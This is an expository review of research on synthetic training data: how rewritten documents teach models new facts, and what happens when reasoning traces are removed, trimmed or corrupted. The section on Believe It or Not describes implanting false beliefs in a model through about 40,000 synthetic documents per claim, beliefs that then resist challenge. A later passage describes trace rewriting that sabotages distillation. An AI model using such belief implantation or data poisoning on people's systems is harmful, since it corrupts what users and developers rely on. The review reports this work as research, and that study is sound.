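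A company that wants a model to answer questions about its own manuals faces the same problem with real text, because each fact may appear only once or twice. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, using 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how each pair or group of three is related. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn the collection into 455 million tokens this way, then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the result.

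Yang and colleagues tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the documents. Training on EntiGraph's synthetic text raised its accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%, where guessing would give 25%. Training on the original documents left the model slightly worse than before. Training on paraphrases of them helped, but accuracy rose much more slowly as the amount of text grew, and they stopped after 38 million tokens. They also gave the model, without any of this extra training, a search system that put relevant passages in its prompt, which raised its accuracy to 60.35%. EntiGraph alone provided about 80% of that improvement. Using both gave 62.60%.

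Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model of the process. They treat the documents as a network in which two entities have a link if the text states their relation. The student memorises the links it has seen and infers nothing. EntiGraph picks a pair at random and, if a chain of links connects the two, writes the missing relation down. If a book says that Ada is Ben's sister and that Ben owns the mill, a synthetic passage can say how Ada is connected with the mill. After *t* rounds, the share of all possible links that the student has memorised is roughly

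$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

where *p* is the share that the documents state outright, *C* depends on how many pairs a chain can connect, and *μ(k)* is the share of pairs that have a chance *a_k* of getting covered in any one round. For pairs with a 1% chance, 100 rounds cover about 63% and 200 rounds about 87%, so returns diminish. The curve also has a ceiling, because no amount of rewriting can produce a relation that does not follow from the source. The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, although a formula with this many adjustable parts could fit many smooth curves.

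In this account, rewriting adds no new information but does reasoning that the student would otherwise have to do. GPT-4 is also far better at reading comprehension than the student, and it answered 86.09% of the questions when given the right document in its prompt. Some of EntiGraph's benefit may therefore come from distilling GPT-4's understanding of the books into the student.

Active Reading, a method from researchers at Meta, makes that explanation less necessary. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model propose ways of studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then carry them out. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words from each of several methods. One test used obscure questions based on Wikipedia, and another used questions about company financial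 reports. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Training text | Wikipedia | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, with the type of test known | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| No further training, but documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

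The 66.3% came from text written by an 8-billion-parameter model. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the text, the score was 62.3%, so a stronger teacher was not the source of the gain. Coverage of the answers was not the source either. Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of them than Active Reading did. They also found less repetition of phrases in the Active Reading text and suspect that its diversity explains the gain. Their suspicion fits the biography experiments, but they did not test it by varying diversity while holding everything else fixed.

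The table also shows that the small-model results carry over only partly. Repeating the original documents helped a little here, but had almost no effect on the biographies. A model with ordinary pretraining has already seen many facts in varied forms, and Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity result suggests that this should help somewhat. On the financial questions, many of which need calculation or other reasoning, trained models still did far worse than the same base model with the documents in its prompt. A model that can recall a fact when asked directly may still be unable to combine it with others.

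Learning some facts can also interfere with learning others. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many documents, accuracy on the original Wikipedia questions fell sharply. They restored it by using a higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text, but could not explain why this worked. They then rewrote all of Wikipedia into a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered 23.5% of the questions on the full SimpleQA benchmark, the source of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 7.3% for its base model.

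### Do implanted facts affect reasoning and survive challenge?

Answering questions is a narrow form of use. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by training models on false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) or that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They measured "belief" by whether a model applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally as it does true statements.

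Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 varied documents for each claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared the fine-tuned model with one that had persuasive instructions in its prompt, and with one whose parameters associated with the fact had been edited directly. Then they asked each model for things like code for a smart oven or a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

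Both the prompted model and the one trained on documents usually applied the false claim in such tasks, while directly edited models mostly failed to. Applying the claim takes much more than recalling a birth city. But the documents were based on detailed descriptions that included the claim's likely consequences, so some of the apparent reasoning may be recall. Slocum and colleagues also found that models trained only on paraphrases of the description generalised less well than models trained on varied documents, which is consistent with the biography and Active Reading results.

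Only the model trained on documents usually kept to the claim when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the trained one sometimes argued back with details from its training documents. Letting a Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made hardly any difference.

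A model may need to train on many documents about a fact before it can use the fact reliably. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant of the standard training method that puts a tag stating the fact before each document, so that a developer can later switch the fact on by including it in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the effect did not withstand repeated objections. The variant used 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for the standard method, so the weakness may come from the smaller number of documents rather than the tag.

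What a model has learned may withstand argument and still be lost in further training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model compassion towards animals. They report in their abstract that the advantage over ordinary instruction examples disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated fine-tuning, but claim in their list of contributions that the effect survives later fine-tuning. The evidence is therefore unsettled, and facts may behave differently from values such as compassion.

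Slocum and colleagues also used probes, in this case trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, both in models trained on documents and in prompted models. Because the prompted models abandoned the claims so easily, passing this test is little evidence of how firmly a model will keep to a claim. A stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them in a smaller Llama model. It missed only the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training data ended.

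Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text making the same claim and asked what was wrong. Training on the 40,000 documents had added a new answer without removing the old one, and the wording of the request determined which one the model gave.

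## What happens when reasoning traces are removed from training?

Developers also use synthetic text to teach procedures, such as how to work through a maths problem, and much of that text consists of reasoning traces. The most direct test of whether the traces help is answer-only training, in which researchers delete the traces, train the same base model on just the problems and final answers, and compare it with a model trained on the full solutions. For the question "What is 15% of 80?", the full-solution model trains on "10% is 8, 5% is 4, so 12" and the answer-only model trains on "12". On new problems, the full-solution model writes a trace before it answers, and the answer-only model answers immediately. If the full-solution model solves more of them, the traces made the difference, but the experiment can't show how, because deleting a trace removes several things at once.

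### What else disappears with the trace

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A model with 12 layers, for example, processes information in 12 stages before it produces a token. If it first writes "10% is 8", it can use the 8 as input for the next step. Writing a trace therefore gives the model more steps of computation and a place to keep intermediate results. A model trained only on answers loses both of these, as well as the demonstration of how to solve the problem.

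Removing the reasoning traces also removes most of the training text. A long trace can run to thousands of tokens, while the final answer to a maths problem may take fewer than ten. The models trained with and without traces therefore train on the same number of problems but very different amounts of text.

Extra arms can separate these explanations:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Training on traces or on filler tokens of the same length | The content of the trace, including the intermediate results |
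| Training on filler tokens or on answers only | Extra positions in which to compute |
| Answer-only training with more tokens or with fewer | The amount of training |
| A trace-trained model made to answer at once, or an answer-only model | Anything the traces taught that the model can use without writing it out |

Filler tokens are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, that take the place of the trace. With a filler arm, the gap between the two original models splits in two:

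$$S(\text{trace}) - S(\text{answer}) = \big[S(\text{trace}) - S(\text{filler})\big] + \big[S(\text{filler}) - S(\text{answer})\big]$$

Filler gives the model more positions to compute in, but it doesn't let the model write down a result and read it back. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), commercial models gained nothing in an early experiment that replaced their traces with dots, but some recent models do gain from filler without any special training. On questions that require a chain of three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on a large Qwen model. None did as well as a written trace, and the gain depended on the filler, the prompt and the task. If a filler arm shows no gain, the reason may therefore only be that the model has not learned to use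 that filler.

To match token counts, a researcher can give the answer-only model more problems or more passes through the same ones. But extra problems also add variety, and extra passes make memorising easier. The researcher can instead replace each trace with one of similar length from an unrelated problem. Asking a model for longer or shorter traces is a poorer control because, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out, the request also changes their content.

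The last comparison in the table needs a trace-trained model to answer without first writing a trace, and instructing it to do so may not be enough. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) told reasoning models to give only the answer, in as few tokens as possible. They wrote 38–63% fewer tokens, which still left a good deal of text, and lost 1.4–3.9 points of accuracy. If a researcher cuts off the trace completely, a low score may partly reflect the unfamiliar format, because the model was never trained to answer without a trace.

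A dataset can retain the benefit of reasoning after the reasoning traces are removed, because the answers still depend on them. *General Decision Models* (2026) has a model reason about a question, records the probability it then assigns to each answer, and trains the same model to give those probabilities immediately, without training on the written reasoning.

### A test with generated word problems

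Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested the removal of reasoning traces on problems where a program can check every step. They used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems built by Allen-Zhu, Li and two colleagues. Here is one problem, slightly reworded. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. How many organs does the salt marsh have?

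All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that any result of 23 or more is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The trace goes through five operations:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The text also contains a statement about walruses that the solver has to ignore.

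Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch, on nothing but these problems. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 512 new problems at a time, or about 51 million in all. No training problem needed more than 15 operations. The researchers then tested each model on 4,096 problems of mixed length from the training range and on 4,096 at each of several fixed lengths, up to 23 operations. The arms differed only in what came between the problem and the answer:

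- The clean arm had the correct trace, with no unnecessary steps.
- The no-trace arm had nothing.
- The swapped arm had the trace of an unrelated problem. In one version, this trace had the same number of operations as the correct one.
- The shuffled arms had the correct trace with its opening sentences scrambled into a block of tokens in random order. The rest of the trace stayed intact.

The table gives the percentage of correct final answers:

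| Training trace | Up to 15 operations (mixed) | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Swapped, same number of operations | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
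| First 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Zero is an unusually common answer because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so scores of 16–18% show almost no ability to solve the problems. Two runs of the clean recipe differed by ten points on problems with 23 operations, so gaps of that size on problems of that length may be noise.

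On the mixed test, deleting the traces seems to cost only 12 points. At 15 operations it costs 74. The mixed test hides this because nearly half of its problems need four operations or fewer, and the no-trace model solved all of those:

| Operations | Clean | No trace | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 58.2 | 36.6 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
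| 15 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 |

A small model can apparently do a few operations internally before it answers, but for longer problems it needs to write down intermediate results. If most of the problems are easy, the average score can therefore make traces look almost unnecessary.

### Traces from the wrong problem

The swapped arm keeps the length of the traces, the amount of training text and the room to compute, and removes only the connection between trace and problem. The swapped model did no better than the no-trace model, and at most lengths it did somewhat worse. So neither extra room to compute nor extra training text can explain the clean model's lead in this experiment, unless the irrelevant traces also did harm that cancelled out a benefit.

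The swapped model seems to have written its traces without using them to find the answers. For two different problems, with correct answers of 11 and 7, it wrote the same derivation about canned peas and canned broth, changing only the letters it used as names, and then answered both correctly. When training traces have nothing to do with their problems, the most a model can learn from them is what traces usually look like.

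A very different task gave a similar result. *From Reasoning LLMs to BERT* (2025) distilled a large model that judges search results into a much smaller one. The small model did about as well without the traces as with ordinary distillation, and worse than that with random traces from other examples. Puduppully and colleagues, however, discuss earlier work on solving mazes in which models trained on swapped traces sometimes did best on unfamiliar types of maze. They suggest this is because those mazes varied in layout within a fixed grid, while longer word problems need more sequential steps.

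### Scrambled traces that still help

Scrambling the first 10% of sentences made no measurable difference, although no trace from that model passed the checker. The scrambling actually destroyed 21% of the tokens, because it always extended to the end of a sentence. But the opening sentence of a trace can only define a quantity that doesn't depend on any other, such as the 18 ilea, and the model can find such numbers in the problem itself.

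The 30% arm is more informative. At 15 operations it scored 74.9%, and 69.4% in a second training run, compared with 24.7% for no trace. In one solution, the model writes a jumble of words, symbols and numbers, then a proper sentence that uses B = 13. No readable text defines B, but 13 is the correct value for the quantity needed there. A later sentence uses K = 22, also correctly. The model had worked out these values in or before the jumble, though a reader can't follow how.

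With half of the sentences scrambled, the benefit remained only for problems within the training range. With three quarters or more scrambled, most attempts at problems beyond that range never reached an answer. A fully scrambled trace was also worse than no trace on the mixed test, at 66.6% compared with 87.6%.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

The clean model trained only on valid traces, but it didn't always write valid ones. The checker tests whether a trace defines each name before using it, uses the right quantities in each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in question. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of the clean model's correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

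At 23 operations, that comes to 750 answers. In about half of them, the names and arithmetic were all correct, and a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem. Nearly always, a step had used the wrong quantity. In 234 cases this made no difference because the wrong quantity or result happened to have the right value, and in 119 the model later multiplied the error by zero. Errors that leave the answer unchanged are probably more common here than in ordinary mathematics, because there are only 23 possible values and so many quantities are zero.

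The clean traces clearly helped the model solve longer problems, so it may well have done some useful computation. But these results mean that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a correct derivation as problems get harder than the training data.

Models trained on iGSM usually work out only the quantities that the question needs, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. But their training traces also contain only those calculations, so the models may be copying them. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces with calculations for every quantity in the problem, the share of generated traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40% on 15-operation problems.

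They also gave the clean model its usual problems with the question changed to ask about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant statements. Most of the extra steps led towards answering the original question, so the model had partly learned to work towards the quantity that questions usually ask for. Still, more than 90% of its correct answers had no unnecessary steps, so it was largely responding to the new question.

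### Larger students, with and without traces

These models knew nothing except one kind of word problem. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, made a similar comparison with pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their teacher was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reasoning mode that they could switch on or off. It answered every training question both ways, and each student trained on one set of responses. The main dataset had 1.3 million general questions. The table shows average scores on two of the four groups of tests:

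| Student size | Maths, open answer: plain | Maths, open answer: traces | General, multiple choice: plain | General, multiple choice: traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Training on reasoning traces raised the larger student models' maths scores by about 20 points. The traces helped much less with general multiple-choice questions and made the smallest student worse. In a second experiment, which used 300,000 maths questions for training, the smallest student scored 31.8 on general open-ended tasks when trained on plain answers and 8.2 when trained on traces.

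The plain responses to maths questions usually show some working, so training on them is not strictly answer-only. For one problem about a limit, the plain response has 1,417 characters and the response with a trace has 11,225. The comparison is therefore between short and long working, and removing all working could have a larger effect. The students trained on traces may also have had more correct answers to learn from, because a teacher is usually more accurate when it reasons.

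Boizard and colleagues were mainly interested in computing power. A student trained on traces takes more of it to train and run, and a developer could use that extra computing power for a larger student instead. The 7-billion-parameter student with plain answers scored about as well in maths as the 1.5-billion one with traces (45.0 and 43.7), but the smaller student took 1.6 times as much computing power to train. For the same amount of computing power, plain answers were generally as good or better. Traces became competitive only on open-ended tasks and with students of at least 7 billion parameters. These comparisons help developers decide how to use limited computing power, but they don't isolate the effect of the traces, because the students also differ in size.

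Mixing traces with plain answers in the training data comes closer to isolating what students learn from traces, apart from the extra computation that longer responses allow. When traces made up 25–50% of a shuffled dataset, students improved considerably in maths but still wrote short responses, so they had learned something from the traces that they could use without writing long ones. Above 50%, they switched to long traces. When developers instead trained on plain answers first and traces afterwards, 25% traces was enough for most of the full accuracy benefit.

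### Broad tasks and deep tasks

In both of these experiments, traces helped most with tasks that need several steps. But *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) found that on some logic problems, traces helped less as the chain of reasoning got longer.

Tong and colleagues built a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which deals with combinations such as "if p, then q" and "p or q". A program supplied a proof that each statement was true or false. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. The trace arm trained on the statement, the proof and the verdict, and the direct arm trained on the statement and the verdict alone.

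The dataset has four parts, which differ in breadth (how many distinct statements there are of a given size) and depth (how many steps a proof takes). Traces generally helped on the two broad parts, especially with larger models. Direct answers won on the two narrow ones. The largest gap was about 50 points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on statements about the pigeonhole principle. This is the rule that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole contains two or more pigeons. The proofs are the deepest in the dataset and can grow exponentially with the size of the statement. (A boule is a round loaf, which stands for the broad and shallow tasks, and a baguette stands for the narrow and deep ones.)

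The trace models did worse than the direct models because, on deep statements, they often kept writing and never reached a verdict, though they generally made fewer wrong classifications. A true-or-false question from a narrow family may also be easier to answer directly, if the statements have regularities that make a proof unnecessary. The word problems in iGSM have 23 possible answers and far shorter traces, which may be why traces helped so much there even at 20 operations.

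Tong and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a much simpler task that they could analyse mathematically. It has *B* separate chains of *D* symbols, and the model has to decide whether one symbol leads to another. The direct model answers from the two symbols alone. The trace model first lists all the symbols in the second one's chain. Both are single-layer models of width *H*, the number of values that represent each symbol. On pairs further apart than any in training, accuracy changed with the number of chains as follows:

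$$\text{direct: accuracy} \propto B^{-2}, \qquad \text{trace: accuracy roughly constant}$$

Breadth therefore favours traces. Depth has the opposite effect. The longest chain that a model could learn grew as

$$\text{direct: } D \propto H, \qquad \text{trace: } D \propto \sqrt{H}$$

so a model four times as wide could handle chains four times as long with direct answers but only twice as long with traces. Tong and colleagues trace this to the length of the list. As it grows, the information that the model needs for its verdict is spread more thinly over many symbols, and the right answer becomes harder to make out. This is not quite the failure in the logic experiment, where the main problem was that models didn't stop. It does show that long traces can be a disadvantage for more than one reason.

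The traces in both tasks were fixed and formal. Models that learn to write their own traces through reinforcement learning may cope better with long ones, but Tong and colleagues did not test this.

### Tasks where traces add little

Some tasks, such as image classification, have no chain of steps to write down. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026) compared training on image labels with training on written reasoning about each image. Models trained on labels alone scored about half a point higher on both datasets. The difference is tiny, but the reasoning traces made the training text much longer without improving the results.

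The effect of removing traces depends on the kind of judgement. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) trained models to predict human ratings, with and without traces that explain how a rater might have reached each one. It concluded that the traces were essential.

The effect of training on traces also depends on how capable the model was beforehand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* compares versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 models with and without extensive training on traces. On easy maths problems, the version of Phi-4 with this training was 6.7 points less accurate and used 16 times as many tokens. For the smaller Phi-4-mini, the same kind of training raised accuracy by 15 points.

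Training on traces can also harm a model that is supposed to answer directly. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) uses a reasoning version of a model to improve a version that answers immediately, and normally deletes the traces from the training outputs. When the researchers left them in, both versions got worse at once and did not recover.

### Removing only the middle

Between full traces and none, a developer can keep part of each trace. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 difficult questions with long traces. They divided each trace into steps at its blank lines and trained on different selections of them. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, a set of graduate-level science questions and MATH-500:

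| Part of the trace in training | Qwen2.5, 32B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.51 | 63.91 |
| Beginning only | 73.67 | 60.99 |
| End only | 71.83 | 56.98 |
| Beginning and end | 75.19 | 64.48 |
| Random steps | 70.92 | 58.20 |

The arm with random deletions kept as many steps as the arm that kept the beginning and end, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference between them. The beginning of a long trace sets up the problem and the end brings the results together, while the middle often repeats checks or follows dead ends. Random deletion leaves gaps in all three parts.

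It is less certain that trimmed traces work better than full ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, most of the advantage came from AIME, where 4.4 points is little more than one problem in 30. But trimming also gave small average gains for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100,000 questions from OpenThoughts. Removing the middle of the traces therefore seems to have done no harm.

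Having another language model shorten the traces worked much worse. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 60.08 after training on these summaries, which were supposed to keep the essential reasoning. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the rewriting disrupted the wording and structure of the original traces.

How much of a reasoning trace a developer can safely delete depends on which model generated it. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that random deletions damaged traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b far more than those from DeepSeek-R1, which contain more redundant steps.

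Hwang and colleagues tried the same idea in reinforcement learning, but the model still wrote its whole trace, and training ignored the middle 20% when adjusting the parameters. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model trained this way scored 34.5 on average, compared with 25.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The version that had already learned to follow instructions and reason scored 52.4, compared with 51.2. Because these models could still use the middle of the trace to compute their answers, the result concerns which tokens are worth learning from and doesn't test whether the model needs to write them.

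## Do the reasoning traces have to be correct?

Corrupting a reasoning trace is a finer test than removing it, because researchers can damage one property of the trace and leave the rest in place. Take the trace "10% is 8. Wait, let me check: 80 ÷ 10 = 8. 5% is 4, so 12." Here are five ways to damage it:

| Property | Corrupted trace |
|---|---|
| Final answer | "10% is 8. Wait, let me check: 80 ÷ 10 = 8. 5% is 4, so 14." |
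| Digits | "73% is 2. Wait, let me check: 19 ÷ 46 = 5. 8% is 0, so 37." |
| Keywords | "10% is 8. 80 ÷ 10 = 8. 5% is 4, so 12." |
| Order | "5% is 4, so 12. Wait, let me check: 80 ÷ 10 = 8. 10% is 8." |
| Relevance | "A week has 7 days, so 3 weeks have 21 days." |

A student that does just as well without one of these properties did not need it. In the generated word problems, a trace from the wrong problem helped the student no more than having no trace. Experiments with pretrained models and with mazes have given quite different results.

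### Six kinds of damage

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the widest set of corruptions to reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already solve many competition problems, on 17,000 maths and coding solutions from DeepSeek-R1. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7 to 56.7. LoRA, which changed fewer than 5% of the parameters, worked about as well as full fine-tuning.

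To find out which features of the traces mattered, the researchers took 4,618 correct responses to maths problems from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Each response had a long trace, with checks and false starts, followed by a tidy worked solution. They damaged the responses in various ways, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the Qwen model on each version and averaged its scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and a set of Olympiad problems.

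The base model averaged 54.2. (The paper's main table prints 56.7, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, and the paper gives that figure elsewhere.) Training on the intact solutions raised the average to 66.3, and training on the same number of solutions with wrong final answers raised it to 63.1. The other kinds of damage came in several strengths:

| Damage | Mild | Heavy | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
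| Random digits | 64.5 (20%) | 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
| Keywords removed | 62.3 (20%) | 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test, and three of them account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between training on wrong answers and training on correct ones. Removing half of the keywords also appears to lower the score less than removing a fifth, which is probably noise. Still, removing every "Wait" and "Let me check" lowered the score by only about 3 points, so the student did not depend on those phrases.

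The digits are harder to interpret. With 70% of them random, the traces are full of statements like "1 + 1 = 3", yet the student scored 62.0. With all of them random, it scored 2.7. One likely reason is that random errors partly cancel out in training. If a fraction *q* of the digits is replaced at random, the chances of finding the right digit or one particular wrong digit at a given position are

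$$P(\text{right}) = 1 - q + \frac{q}{10}, \qquad P(\text{one particular wrong digit}) = \frac{q}{10}$$

At *q* = 0.7 the right digit has probability 0.37 and each wrong digit 0.07, so the right digit is still by far the best guess. At *q* = 1 every digit has probability 0.1, and the data contain no information about which is right. The student also has to guess from unreliable earlier digits, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it does make the result at 70% poor evidence that the numbers in a trace don't matter. The score of 2.7, far below the base model's, suggests that the student had learned to write random digits, perhaps even in its final answers.

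### Copying the form without the benefit

For the last three kinds of damage, Li and colleagues used a language model to divide each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, included a check or changed direction. They then shuffled, deleted or replaced some of the steps but left the worked solution at the end intact.

When Li and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps, the student still imitated the style of long reasoning. It wrote three to eight times as many tokens as the base model. It also used the reasoning keywords 20 to 90 times per response, while the base model used them at most about once per hundred responses. Li and colleagues put the increase at 45-fold, which is far lower than their own tables imply. The student's average score was 53.5, slightly below the base model's. It solved three more AIME problems than the base model and five fewer AMC problems.

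The student trained entirely on steps from other problems is an even clearer case. Each step made sense in its original solution, but a step about counting might appear in a geometry problem. The student learned to use about 40 keywords per response and scored 44.5. It would refer to earlier steps that did not exist, or announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". It also wrote about 5,300 tokens on every test, however hard the problems were, while the student trained on intact traces wrote about 3,600 on MATH-500 and 13,100 on the harder AIME.

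Shuffling a reasoning trace changes the order of its steps but keeps them all on the right problem. A student model trained on shuffled traces opened more than 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

The student trained only on worked solutions is a better comparison than the untrained base model, though. Deleting all the steps left the full worked solutions in the data, and training on them lowered the average from 54.2 to 49.5. Fine-tuning on short solutions from another maths dataset lowered it to about 44. Training on short solutions evidently harmed this particular model, which hid part of the traces' benefit. Compared with the student that saw only worked solutions, intact traces added 16.8 points and fully shuffled traces added 6.6. Steps from other problems lowered the average by another 5 points.

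### Traces that end in a wrong answer

A solution with a wrong final answer can contain dozens of correct steps and a single slip, so the small loss from wrong answers does not mean that a student can learn from bad reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, training separate models on 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. Training on the incorrect traces kept most of the gain in mathematics, and correctness also made little difference in science, coding and general reasoning. However, a teacher tends to fail on harder problems, and OpenThoughts found hard questions to be the most useful for training. The incorrect set may therefore have had better questions, which could have offset some of the damage from its errors.

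Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, came closer to changing only the answer. They first asked GPT-4o, which does not normally write long traces, to imitate the style of a reasoning model. Their prompt listed phrases such as "Wait" and "What if" and told the model to frame the problem, explore, verify and then draw its results together. They kept about 18,000 solutions with correct answers. For another arm, GPT-4o-mini altered these solutions so that they led to wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved by three student models:

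| Training data | Llama, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o traces, wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o traces, correct answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces, correct answers | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

Training on the altered traces produced between 41% and 52% of the gain from the correct ones. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, traces with wrong answers produced about 74%. Those wrong answers were the teacher's own mistakes, so they usually followed from the reasoning before them. In Lippmann and Yang's traces, the reasoning was correct until close to the end, where it reached a conclusion that did not fit. This may teach a student to ignore its own reasoning when it answers, which could explain the larger loss.

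Despite their title, Lippmann and Yang do not claim that style alone improves reasoning, because most of each altered trace was still correct. Their GPT-4o traces are also limited evidence for imitation of style, since they contained real solutions as well as the listed phrases.

Other work has found much larger losses when the damage is deliberate. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a way for developers to stop others from copying their models. A language model rewrites each trace, following an instruction optimised to make the text bad for training. On school arithmetic, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 57.7 after training on the original traces, 8.6 after training on the rewritten ones and 5.2 after training on answers alone. The rewriting removed nearly all of the benefit of training on traces rather than answers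 alone, so random digits and natural mistakes are a poor guide to how much harm a trace can do.

How familiar the text is to the student model may also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that traces written by a model could teach better than solutions written by people, even when the model's final answers were wrong. The proposed reason is that model-written text is closer to what the student would produce itself, so the student has less to change to learn from it. Comparing correct human solutions with incorrect model solutions changes both correctness and familiarity, so the benefit of familiar text can hide the harm from wrong answers.

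### Solving one maze with the trace of another

In all these experiments, the students had already learned a lot of mathematics. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided that complication in *Beyond Semantics* by training models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

Their traces came from A\*, a standard search program. A\* keeps a list of cells that it could visit next and always picks the cell *n* with the lowest value of

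$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

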